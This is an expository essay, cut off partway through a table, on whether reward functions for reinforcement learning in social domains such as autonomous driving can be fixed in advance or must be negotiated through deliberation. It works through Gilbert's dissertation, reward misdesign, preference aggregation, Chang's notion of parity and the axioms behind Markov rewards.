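# Can Reinforcement Learning Objectives for Social Domains Be Fixed in Advance, or Must Their Norms Be Negotiated?

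## What does it mean to fix an objective in advance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots. Someone has to decide how to score behavior, and usually does so before training starts. This is easy for chess, because the rules already determine who has won. It is harder for driving, because a car shares the road with people who have different expectations about how it will behave.

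In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (doctoral dissertation, University of California, Berkeley), Gilbert (2021) argued that agreement on good behaviour in social domains comes from deliberation, and that "data aggregation or computation alone" cannot produce it. Researchers who study how machines can learn human values and how to combine many people's preferences have replies, but how good those replies are depends a lot on what we mean by fixing an objective in advance.

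### A car at a four-way stop

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which is everything outside the agent's direct control. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* assigns this number to each state or action. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2025) lays out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the sum averaged over everything that might happen by chance. The designer's choice of states, actions and rewards is the *specification* of the task.

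Here is an invented case. A self-driving car has halted at a four-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach. Another car has pulled up on its right at the same moment. The self-driving car can go or wait, and its designer has chosen these rewards:

- +10 for clearing the junction
- −1 for each second of waiting
- −2 for braking hard
- −5 for a collision

If the car waits, the other driver takes three seconds to cross, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. Suppose that if the car goes at once, there is an 80% chance that the other driver holds back, for a total of 10. There is a 15% chance that both cars move and the self-driving car brakes hard before getting through, for a total of 8. In the remaining 5% of cases they collide, for a total of −5. The expected total for going is 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × (−5) = 8.95, which is more than the 7 for waiting, so the best policy is to go,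 even though it leads to a collision 5% of the time.

An algorithm that finds this policy has worked correctly. The fault is in the penalty of 5, and changing that one number changes the best behaviour:

| Penalty for a collision | Expected total if the car goes | Total if it waits | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.95 | 7 | Go |
| 44 | 7.00 | 7 | Either |
| 50 | 6.70 | 7 | Wait |

Since each second of waiting carries a penalty of 1, the collision penalty also sets an exchange rate between collisions and delay. At the break-even point, a collision counts for as much as 44 seconds of delay. There is no reason in the arithmetic to prefer one rate to another, so the rate has to be chosen on other grounds.

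The choice of states matters too, though people notice it less. Gilbert points out that human drivers at a four-way stop notice hand gestures, horns and the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, while an autonomous car may detect only its distance from other vehicles. Suppose the other driver waves the self-driving car through, and drivers who wave never then move. Going is now worth 10 and waiting 7, whatever the penalty for a collision. But if the state contains only distances, no amount of training can produce a policy that responds to the wave.

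### The reward hypothesis

That example put delay, a jolt to the passengers and an injury to a stranger on one scale. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is the general claim that this is always possible. In Sutton's words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis jointly to Sutton and to Michael Littman, another computer scientist, who restated it in 2017. It is close to a founding assumption of the field, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

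The reward hypothesis is true of only some goals, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the conditions a goal must meet. The paper also distinguishes an agent's own goals from goals that a designer wants the agent to pursue. Driving is the second kind, but the designer is only one of the people whose wishes count. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and add that the right weights may differ by region. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function conforms to the interests of such a group.

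Even if the hypothesis holds for driving, it only guarantees that a suitable reward function exists. Somebody still has to find it.

### Where the reward comes from

The oldest method is to write the reward by hand. A typical example is the reward function in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which gives 1.5 for each unit of distance forward, up to 0.5 for speed, −5 for a collision and +10 for reaching the destination. If the unit is a metre, less than four metres of progress offsets the penalty for a crash, although a crash that ends the drive also loses the car any later reward. Even terms that seem uncontroversial involve choices. Progress has no standard definition, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Some designers measure it by distance travelled and others by speed, and under such measures a car can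 collect the reward while driving away from its goal.

Knox and colleagues checked how well hand-written rewards capture judgements that nobody would dispute. They examined ten published reward functions for autonomous driving, nine of which allowed them to compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with never leaving the parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total reward. For each function, they then calculated how rare collisions must be before driving scores better than staying parked, the same kind of break-even calculation as in the table above. In all nine cases, the break-even collision rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

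These were research prototypes, one of them set in a racing game, and they are poor evidence about what commercial fleets use. The way their rewards were designed is more telling. Eight of the publications described this process, and in all eight the researchers adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. So the researchers were applying a standard of good driving, much of which they never wrote into the formula.

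*Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to recover such unwritten standards from what people do, by searching for a reward function under which their behaviour would be best. Suppose a human driver in the situation above chooses to wait. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is the better choice only if 0.15 times the penalty for hard braking plus 0.05 times the penalty for a collision is more than 2.5. Penalties of 2 for hard braking and 50 for a collision fit this, but so do penalties of 16 and 5, which would mean the driver minds hard braking more than a crash. Watching the driver in other situations, where hard braking is likely and a collision is not, would help to distinguish these possibilities, but some ambiguity usually remains. Gilbert gives an everyday example: someone who fills a glass with water may be thirsty or may be rinsing the glass. The method is attractive because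 a recovered reward function can guide the car at junctions where nobody has demonstrated what to do.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, engineers collect people's judgements instead of watching them act. Raters see two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and pick the better one, and engineers fit a reward function to many such choices. A common formula sets the probability that a rater prefers A to 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. Equal rewards mean an even split, and if A's reward is higher by 2, about 88% of raters choose A. Engineers then train the system using the fitted reward. This is a standard way of training chatbots, and Murphy also covers a variant in which another AI system supplies the feedback.

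Suppose 60% of raters prefer a car that edges forward at the stop line and 40% prefer one that holds back. Fitting one reward function to all of them gives edging forward a reward about 0.4 higher than holding back. A policy that only maximises this reward will edge forward every time, and the minority's view will have no effect on what the car does.

### Norms, and two ways of lacking one

Traffic is a *social domain*, a sphere of shared activity in which people hold one another to expectations. Its *normative structure*, following Gilbert, is the pattern of behaviour that people in it feel entitled to expect of one another. Feeling entitled to expect behaviour is different from predicting it, so an accurate forecast of what drivers do doesn't establish what they owe each other. For example, many drivers roll through stop signs, and an experienced pedestrian learns to predict this, but still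 feels wronged when one of them nearly hits her.

People can arrive at a collective standard by *aggregation*, which combines many people's recorded behaviour, ratings or votes into one result by a fixed rule, as when a reward is fitted to raters' comparisons. They can also do so by *deliberation*, in which they exchange and weigh reasons about what to aim at, and may change their aims as a result. Suppose a town wants to set the acceptable delay at a busy junction. It could poll residents and take the median answer, say 20 seconds. Or it could hold a meeting, where a parent mentions that children cross there on the way to school, and residents end up discussing whether through traffic belongs on that street at all. The poll could not have produced that result, because the town had already decided that delay was the thing to settle. Gilbert likewise describes deliberation as "a reappraisal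 of the frame itself" as well as reasoning within it.

The meeting may not produce a better answer than the poll, since people with a free evening may dominate it. But the two procedures do different things, so the right choice depends on the problem.

That depends partly on why the designer lacks a standard. Under *normative uncertainty*, a standard exists, but the system or its designer does not know it. For example, when two cars reach a four-way stop together, the usual American rule is that the driver on the left gives way to the driver on the right. The designer of the toy car above evidently did not know this rule, since the reward contains no penalty for taking another driver's turn. The designer could easily learn it from the driver's handbook or from recordings of enough junctions to show the pattern.

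Under *normative indeterminacy*, no agreed standard exists yet for the system to discover. Gilbert asks whether people want to live in a city where pedestrians can cross without looking, which could happen if most cars were autonomous and reliably stopped for anyone who stepped into the road. People would then have to decide whether pedestrians may walk out wherever they like or should sometimes wait for traffic. The question hasn't arisen because present customs developed around human drivers, who might fail to stop, and pedestrians fear being hit. A million hours of video from today's streets would show how people behave under that fear, but not what they would choose without it, because they have never faced that choice.

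The line between the two conditions is open to dispute. Someone who believes there is always a fact about what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over will treat the pedestrian case as unusually deep uncertainty. The data do not distinguish the two conditions either. If half the drivers in a sample yield and half do not, they may be following a rule that depends on a feature nobody recorded, or there may be no rule.

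### Content, form and procedure

At least three things could be fixed in advance. The *content* of an objective is what it rewards or penalises and by how much, such as a penalty of 50 for a collision. Its *form* is the kind of thing it is, which in standard reinforcement learning is a single number whose expected sum the system maximises. The *procedure* is how the content is set and later changed, including who decides, on what evidence, and how often.

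One of these can be fixed while another is left open. A company that refits its reward function every month to new comparisons from raters keeps the form but leaves the content open. A rule that a car must never enter a junction while somebody is on the crossing has definite content but a different form, since no gain in time can outweigh a breach. A legislature works under a fixed procedure and can rewrite nearly everything else.

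Much of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback is that the designer no longer has to know the content of the objective beforehand. But both methods normally still use a single number as the reward, and both require procedural decisions that are easy to make without noticing, such as which drivers to record or which raters to hire, and how to treat them when they disagree. Hand-written rewards also involve a procedure, usually an informal one. Knox and colleagues object to engineers adjusting a reward to make their algorithm perform better, but accept a revision when watching the trained car has changed the designer's understanding of good driving. This is sensible engineering advice, but it counts only the designer's change of mind.

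Gilbert's argument applies differently to each of these three. Gilbert argues directly against fixing the content for a social domain in advance, and casts doubt on the single number. But Gilbert asks for more advance work on procedure than engineers usually do, because developers should build channels through which the people affected can change the states, actions and rewards over time, and should build them before anyone needs them.

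## Why might a domain's norms have to be settled by deliberation?

When a self-driving car turns left badly, engineers can simulate more left turns and let it practise. Gilbert argued that this remedy runs out, in *Mapping the Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a white paper that the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley published in February 2021 and that became the third chapter of the dissertation. More practice improves a car by some measure of good driving, but it can't tell the engineers whether they have the right measure. The white paper makes three claims:

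1. Consensus on a domain's norms comes from deliberation, not from data and computation alone.
2. Norms take effect and change through distinct kinds of feedback, in particular through markets, which pursue optimisation, and politics, which pursues collective definitions of the good.
3. Developers need to build interfaces to both markets and politics.

A rider who gives up on a slow robotaxi service is giving market feedback, and the company can respond by changing a weight in its reward function. But residents who persuade the council to keep the service off their street raise the question of what the street is for. Gilbert worries that a company would treat both in the same way. It could add terms for congestion, pollution and road wear, tune them city by city, and come to see boycotts and zoning laws as inefficient ways of reporting these problems, without anyone having discussed what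 makes a good neighbourhood.

The "political economy" of the title is the study of where the reward hypothesis stops holding in a given domain. In *Assumptions of Making Things Computable*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2021) asked whether the issue is instead who gets to decide, and who chooses the measurable stand-ins for a goal. I think this is the better question, because even a reward function that captured a set of goals perfectly would leave open whose goals they were.

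### A car that runs over broken glass

Gilbert's main example is a car whose vision system has trouble recognising street debris, which is a problem in areas with many homeless people. The car has no accidents and usually arrives on time, but it occasionally drives over plastic or glass, which damages the car and possibly the road. The question is whether the car is doing its job badly or has been given the wrong job.

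Engineers could make several repairs, each with a different aim. They could train the vision system further so that the car can use every street, or restrict the car to the cleaner streets that suit it. They could also build a tougher chassis, which would protect the car but do nothing for the road.

As an invented example, suppose the reward function deducts 1 point for each minute of travel and 3 for each piece of debris the car hits. The direct route takes 10 minutes with two pieces of debris on average, for a total of −16. The detour takes 14 minutes and has no debris, for −14, so the car learns to take the detour. If debris costs only 1 point, the direct route scores −12 and the car learns to take that instead. Neither reward function includes a penalty for the taxi service that people on the littered street may have lost. The designer could add one, but would first have to decide that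 those people have a claim to be served.

Another option is to change the street. Gilbert cites the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested that companies should work with government to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building cars that can cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. In the debris case, a company could raise the car's score by paying for street cleaning, joining a local effort against homelessness, or trying to keep homeless people away from its profitable routes.

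Whether the robotaxi is failing at its job depends on which streets someone has decided it must serve. If the city's licence requires service on every street, the detour is a breach and the poor vision is an ordinary engineering fault. If nobody has decided which streets it must serve, we can't yet say whether it is failing.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept all of this, since the hypothesis is only that a suitable reward exists. Gilbert partly concedes that a single utility function for driving may exist, although nobody has written it down. The example is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but it is a reason not to use the hypothesis to justify leaving the choice to the company.

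### What a stop sign does

A stop sign is red to get drivers' attention, has eight sides so they can distinguish it from other signs at a distance, and carries a word instructing them to stop. A vision system can learn to detect all of these features. Gilbert argues that the sign also *makes* the junction a stop. Driving through becomes an offence, where halting might otherwise have been only a courtesy. Planners put the sign there after deciding what kind of road this was and how cars should behave toward everyone else on it. A car that recognises every stop sign has learned the results of such decisions, but this doesn't equip it to make new ones.

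Gilbert also argues that a fleet of autonomous cars will be more like a stop sign than a driver. One motorist who leaves a long gap to the car in front has little effect on anyone else. But in simulations Gilbert cites, autonomous vehicles could control highway bottlenecks once they made up 10% of traffic. At that scale, a setting in the cars' software works as a rule for everyone on the road, although no public body has adopted it.

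Planners still need data. Crash records and traffic counts are good reasons to put a sign at one junction and not another, but only once planners have some view about how much delay a safer crossing is worth, and to whom.

### Aristotle, Russell and the doctor

Gilbert uses "deliberation" to mean forming such a view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a narrower idea of deliberation, which he finds in Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. On Russell's reading, the end is "fixed and given", and the rational action is the one that reaches it most easily and best. If the outcomes of actions are uncertain, this idea is close to the standard picture of an agent that maximises expected reward.

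Gilbert replies that people who deliberate also reappraise the frame. Both readings have to account for Aristotle's remark that doctors do not deliberate about whether to heal. Taken literally, it favours Russell, since healing is the doctor's fixed end. Gilbert stresses what comes next, which is that doctors do deliberate about how to treat a patient, and new tools can change their sense of what treatment would be prudent. For example, once a mechanical ventilator can keep a dying patient breathing for weeks, a doctor who still aims to heal has to ask whether using it would be healing at all, and so has to work out afresh what that aim requires.

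I doubt that this settles what Aristotle meant, but the argument depends only on the fact that people sometimes revise their understanding of an aim while working out how to pursue it.

Gilbert gives a similar example from transport. A fleet has served a suburb safely for several years, and its operator proposes a fast service to the shops downtown. Local businesses like the plan, but some planners object that it may disrupt the buses that low-income commuters rely on to reach work and buy groceries. The company then offers to take over the bus routes too. The city began by asking whether to license a taxi service, and now has to ask who should run its public transport and for whom. A better estimate of journey times would help with either question, but it wouldn't have shown the city that it needed to move from the first to the second.

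### Wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) described this difficulty in planning, contrasting "tame" problems, such as forcing checkmate in five moves, with the "wicked" problems of social policy. A chess player knows what counts as a solution and can tell when they have found one. For a wicked problem, the remedy depends on how people explain the problem. If street crime comes from too few police, the city should hire more, but if it comes from a lack of opportunity, the city should do something else. The debris example works the same way, because calling it a vision fault, a routing fault or a housing problem largely determines the repair.

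Rittel and Webber also held that in a pluralistic society "there is nothing like the undisputable public good". In their view, policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and it makes no sense to talk of optimal solutions without severe qualifications.

They argued that a planner gets only one attempt, since nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. This part of their case is weaker now, because a company can change its cars' software overnight and can try the change in simulation first. That makes some mistakes much easier to catch or undo. It helps less with effects that are hard to reverse, such as the closure of a bus route for lack of passengers, and it doesn't settle what should count as a mistake.

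### Three views of vagueness

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, quote Rittel and Webber's remark that social problems are never solved, only "re-solved—over and over again". They trace the difficulty to vagueness, for which the classic example is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does, so it is unclear where the boundary lies.

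Epistemicists hold that there is an exact number of grains, although nobody knows what it is. For ontic incomparabilists, no amount of further information would give an objective reason to draw the line in one place and not another. Semantic indeterminists say that the boundary lies where a community agrees to put it, and that communities differ. The paper links each view to a way of handling disputed values in AI and to a favoured kind of feedback. "Safe" is a vague word too, so consider how closely a car may safely pass a cyclist:

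| View | On passing a cyclist | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | A right distance exists, and evidence can reveal it | Preference learning: observe what people do and choose |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No distance can do justice to both the cyclist's security and the driver's time | Refusal: let people reject the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | "Too close" means what a given community takes it to mean | Equitable outcomes: adopt a definition and check how different groups fare |

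Dobbe and colleagues find each kind of feedback inadequate by itself. Preference learning works poorly when people rarely face a given choice, and watching them closely enough to learn their preferences may amount to surveillance. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it is unclear how it alone would lead to a better one. Checking for equitable outcomes requires a definition of fairness, and the available definitions conflict, so the original disagreement becomes a dispute over which definition to use.

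The philosophical views and the kinds of feedback are less closely linked than they appear in the table. An epistemicist could ask a road-safety expert about the proper distance and ignore what drivers do. An engineer who fits a reward to human choices may have no opinion about the paradox of the heap and regard the reward as a convenient approximation. The scheme usefully describes three research communities, but refuting epistemicism would not refute preference learning.

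Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in an earlier paper with the same main title, examined a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a sensitive task.

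Part of that dispute is uncertainty about how many errors the comparison would make at the recommended threshold, which anyone with access to the photographs could check by running it again. The two sides also disagreed about whether a mistaken match that an officer later corrects is a tolerable error or a wrong already done to the person, and counting errors would not resolve that.

### Dissent

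Dobbe and colleagues add *dissent* to the other kinds of feedback, defining it as purposive feedback that falls outside the range of previous inputs and challenges the grounds for consensus on the specification. Suppose a company shows people two clips of a car passing a cyclist and asks which is better. Picking the second clip adds a data point, but someone who says that cars should not be passing cyclists on this street at all has dissented, and the form has no box for that answer. Unlike someone who refuses and wants nothing to do with the system, a dissenter may want the company to change it.

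The idea comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that dissent in a democracy not only restrains the majority but also keeps decision-making deliberative, "undertaken in an experimental spirit", because objections reveal where a policy is going wrong. Dissent matters more when people cannot opt out. Pedestrians, unlike dissatisfied passengers, cannot avoid a company's cars by calling a different taxi. Dobbe and colleagues mention residents of Phoenix, Arizona, who complained that the self-driving car company Waymo had never asked whether they wanted to take part in its testing.

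### Hard choices, for one person and for many

The "hard choices" of the title come from the philosopher Ruth Chang. People usually assume that if two options are comparable, one is better or they are equal. Chang argues for a fourth relation, *parity*. *Parity of Value* (2007) lays out the argument with Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creative genius:

1. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo.
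2. A slightly improved Mozart, "Mozart+", is better than Mozart.
3. Mozart+ is still not better than Michelangelo.
4. So Mozart and Michelangelo are not equal either, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

The artists must therefore be either on a par or impossible to compare. Chang rules out the second possibility with a chain of small steps. She imagines Talentlessi, a very bad composer whom anyone can compare with Michelangelo, improving slightly again and again until he is as good as Mozart. If no single small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

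Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument relies illicitly on the vagueness of "is comparable with", just as the heap puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap". This is awkward for Dobbe and colleagues, who use parity to help with problems that vagueness creates. If Elson is right, they could say instead that some options are incomparable, but they would then lose the attractive part of Chang's view, that people can still reason about such options and choose between them intelligently.

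If parity exists, it is a problem for any objective that consists of a single number. If two options each have a reward of 7, the system treats them as equal, and raising one to 7.1 ranks it higher. But when two options are on a par, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Replacing each number with a range does not help either. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that an interval representation of value is incompatible with parity.

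In Chang's account, which Dobbe and colleagues summarise, a person facing two options that are on a par can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone choosing between a life in accounting and one in music may find that the arguments don't settle the choice, and then decide to be a musician. That commitment gives them a reason to practise.

Chang wrote about a single person or authority. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending the idea to many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which they say makes hard choices political. I have two doubts about the extension. First, a musician who commits to music binds only the musician, but a company that commits to fast driving also binds cyclists, and its commitment gives them no reason to accept the result. Second, people can be in conflict without parity. A cyclist may be sure that cars should pass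 slowly, and a commuter equally sure that they should not. Neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, yet they still need some way to settle the matter. The political problem is real, but the case for deliberation has to rest on something other than Chang's theory.

### The argument in numbered steps

Gilbert doesn't set out the case for deliberation as a list of premises. Here is my reconstruction of how it gets from the examples to the first of the three claims:

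1. Anyone who specifies a reinforcement learning task in a social domain has to take a position on what people there may expect of one another.
2. On some of these matters no agreed standard exists, either because people disagree or because the new system will change the domain.
3. Aggregation and computation can only recover a standard that already exists.
4. So they cannot supply the missing standards.
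5. Apart from aggregation and computation, the only way to reach consensus on a standard is deliberation.
6. So people have to settle these matters by deliberation.

Premise 1 holds even if a designer programs the car to follow only the driver's handbook, because the designer is then taking the position that the unwritten courtesies of the road don't count.

Premise 2 gives two sources of indeterminacy, and disagreement is the weaker one. Two drivers who reach a four-way stop together may disagree about who goes first, but one of them is wrong. People may also disagree about what a rule should be but agree about who gets to make it. Plenty of residents who dislike a speed limit accept that the council had the right to set it, and then a standard exists. Dobbe and colleagues define normative indeterminacy as "the lack of prior standards or forms of consensus". Under this definition, a lack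 of consensus is enough for indeterminacy, but indeterminacy no longer implies that there is nothing to discover. In the 2020 paper the same three authors called their problem "normative uncertainty", so the distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy may not have been obvious to them either. Disagreement that remains after all the facts are in and people have discussed them at length is some evidence of indeterminacy, but not proof, since an epistemicist can always recommend looking further.

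Novelty is a better reason for deliberation, as when pedestrians can count on every car to stop. But Gilbert overstates this in writing that any technical intervention breaks the structure of a domain, since anti-lock brakes changed driving without changing the rules about right of way. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's rival view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles. I expect this to be right about most of what one car does in an hour, but it is less convincing about a fleet large enough to set the pace of a highway. So premise 2 is true of some matters, and someone has to find out which ones.

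Premise 3 is true of much of machine learning. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a newcomer that infers a population's norms by assuming that most others comply with a shared set of norms. This works because the norms already exist, and Gilbert doesn't need to deny this.

But aggregation can also create a standard. If a town votes on whether pedestrians should always have priority, it adopts a rule rather than discovering one that already existed. Computation can produce norms too. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) treated norms as collective patterns of sanctioning. To let useful norms emerge, they trained simulated agents that could all see every act of punishment but otherwise learned separately, with no need to give one another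 reasons.

A defender of premise 3 can answer that such a pattern is not yet a norm in the relevant sense, because a group may consistently punish people for things they are entitled to do. This is a good reply to the simulation but a weaker one to the vote, because a fair vote is one of the usual ways people become entitled to expect compliance. The part of premise 3 that still holds is that a vote needs a question, and counting the votes won't show whether it was the right one to ask.

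### Is deliberation necessary, or are data merely insufficient?

The argument depends most on premise 5, which is its weakest premise. Even if data cannot settle a matter, it does not follow that deliberation must, because custom or an official with the authority to decide can also settle it.

Norms can also be settled by bargaining. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* considers agents with different norms and draws on game-theoretic work on choosing among agreements that benefit everyone. One of its methods implicitly searches for overlap between the standards each agent will accept. Suppose a cyclists' group will accept any passing distance of at least 1.5 metres, and hauliers will accept any up to 1.7. A program could pick 1.6 without either side hearing the other's reasons. If the hauliers' limit were 1.3, there would be no overlap, and at least one side would have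 to change its position or lose.

Gilbert's second claim is that markets, along with politics, put norms into effect and reform them. Customers and companies can do that without discussing what the norms should be, so if the claim is true, deliberation cannot be the only way to settle norms.

The obvious repair is to define "consensus" more strictly. Bargaining and markets may produce rules that people follow, but consensus in this sense requires people to accept a rule for reasons they have considered. This makes premise 5 nearly true by definition, but it also weakens the conclusion, which is now only that a reasoned consensus requires reasoning together. Traffic depends on many rules that most drivers have never thought about, and it isn't obvious that every new rule needs to be accepted for considered reasons.

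The argument shows that data are insufficient for some matters. To show that those matters must be settled by deliberation, it also needs a moral premise, roughly that when a company's choices will set new terms for people who cannot opt out, the company owes them reasons and a chance to respond. I find this plausible for a fleet that reshapes a city's transport, but excessive for the braking curve of a single car. Anderson's point about dissent offers practical support, since objections may expose mistakes that the designers would have missed. But if catching mistakes is the only aim, a good complaints system might be enough without deliberation.

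### Is the claim trivial?

The argument also depends on what counts as deliberation. At one point Gilbert defines it as "a calculation that organizes the flow generated by encounters between recursivity and contingency". Recursivity is roughly a program's repeated application of its own rule, and contingency is whatever could not be predicted with certainty. A doctor thinking alone about a patient would be deliberating by this definition. Gilbert even calls the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a robot learns what a person wants, a deliberative activity with the designer at the centre.

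If deliberation is defined this broadly, it is hard to think of a way to settle norms without it. The engineers in Knox and colleagues' survey may well have revised their idea of good driving as they adjusted their rewards. If that counts, engineers already deliberate whenever they think about what they are doing, and no one would have to do anything new to settle norms by deliberation.

The claim that a domain's norms have to be settled by deliberation is substantive if deliberation means that the people a rule will affect exchange reasons about it, and that what they say can change the aim. Such deliberation can be absent, and in commercial engineering it often is. Requiring it also depends on the moral premise, because an engineer can think hard about what a road is for without consulting anyone. Only this narrower sense of deliberation gives the engineer's company a reason to build channels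 through which other people can change the reward.

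## Can one reward function represent conflicting goals?

Suppose a company builds those channels, and some residents use them to ask that their street stay quiet while others ask for a faster bus route along it. The engineers still have to turn these requests into a reward function. A single number can represent more conflicts than its critics sometimes suggest, but it can't represent some preferences that people seem to have, and researchers now know fairly precisely which ones.

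### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A history is a record of what happened over some stretch of time, such as one drive. Since outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. In their notation, A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means the two are equally good. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and t·A means the event t followed by A.

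| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Preferences do not run in circles |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same third outcome into both options does not change their order |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |
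| Temporal γ-indifference | (1/(1+γ))(t·A) + (γ/(1+γ))B ∼ (1/(1+γ))(t·B) + (γ/(1+γ))A | If t comes before both options, the gap between them is γ times what it was, where γ depends on t and lies between 0 and 1 |

Every axiom except temporal γ-indifference comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if a utility function can represent them. A utility function gives each outcome a number and ranks gambles by their average number. But how much a new event adds to that number may depend on the whole history so far. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and published a version of the theorem that a computer can check.

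The fifth axiom is easiest to understand when γ is 1. One coin toss decides between "a traffic jam, then the scenic route" and "the fast route". Another decides between "a traffic jam, then the fast route" and "the scenic route". Both gambles give the same chance of a jam and the same chance of each route, and the axiom makes them equally good. It therefore rules out caring about which route comes after the jam.

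*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows what a designer has to add when past events change how much the future matters. It assumes memorylessness, meaning that past events never reverse the order of future options. The value of an event t followed by a history h is then r(t) + m(t) × u(h), where r(t) is the reward for t, u(h) is the value of h by itself, and m(t) is a positive multiplier. For example, after an ambulance drops off its patient, a faster road is still better than a slower one, but a minute might matter only a third as much as before, so m for the drop-off is 1/3. A plain sum of rewards has no such multiplier, so it can get the same result only if the state records whether the patient is on board, which allows the reward for each minute to differ.

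### A quiet street or a faster bus

Completeness is the hardest axiom to satisfy when goals are contested. Suppose a planner must choose between keeping a street quiet and running a faster bus route along it. The planner knows the noise levels and journey times, and judges neither option better. A small improvement can test whether the two options are equal, as in the Mozart and Michelangelo example. If they were equal, the planner would prefer a slightly quieter street to the bus route. But when new paving offers that improvement, the planner prefers the repaved street to the original quiet street and still doesn't judge it better than the bus route, so the two options were not equal.

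So the street and the bus route were not equal, and giving each option a single number cannot represent these judgements. The two would need the same number, so the repaved street's higher number would also put it above the bus route.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses this small-improvement test to argue that an agent with a single reward function cannot recognise such a choice as hard. The test does not determine whether the options are on a par, as Chang would say, or impossible to compare, but completeness fails in either case.

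There are two objections to this test. Epistemicists, whom Wang describes as a minority, would say that one option is better and the planner doesn't know which. In that case completeness holds, and the planner's problem is uncertainty. Alternatively, the planner may be treating a rough tie as an exact one and ignoring an improvement too small to bother with. This is plausible for one layer of paving, so the test is more convincing with an improvement that the planner clearly notices and values.

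Some experimental evidence suggests that people can have incomplete preferences. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which some people could defer a choice and others had to choose. Those who could defer chose more consistently, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did.

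The usual training data hide this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose between two options, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. A rater who picks the quiet street may prefer it, or may have picked at random because the form required an answer. Wang doubts that adding a box marked "incommensurable" would help much, because few raters could reliably distinguish incommensurability from being unsure. That is probably true, but a box marked "I can't rank these" would still record that the rater had no clear preference, which a forced choice does not.

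### Several reward functions at once

If one number can't represent the planner's judgements, several can. A standard approach is to use a set of utility functions and to count one option as better only when all of them agree. Here is an invented version with two weightings of quiet and speed:

| Option | Quiet | Speed | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
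| Street as it is | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Repaved street | 8.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Faster bus route | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

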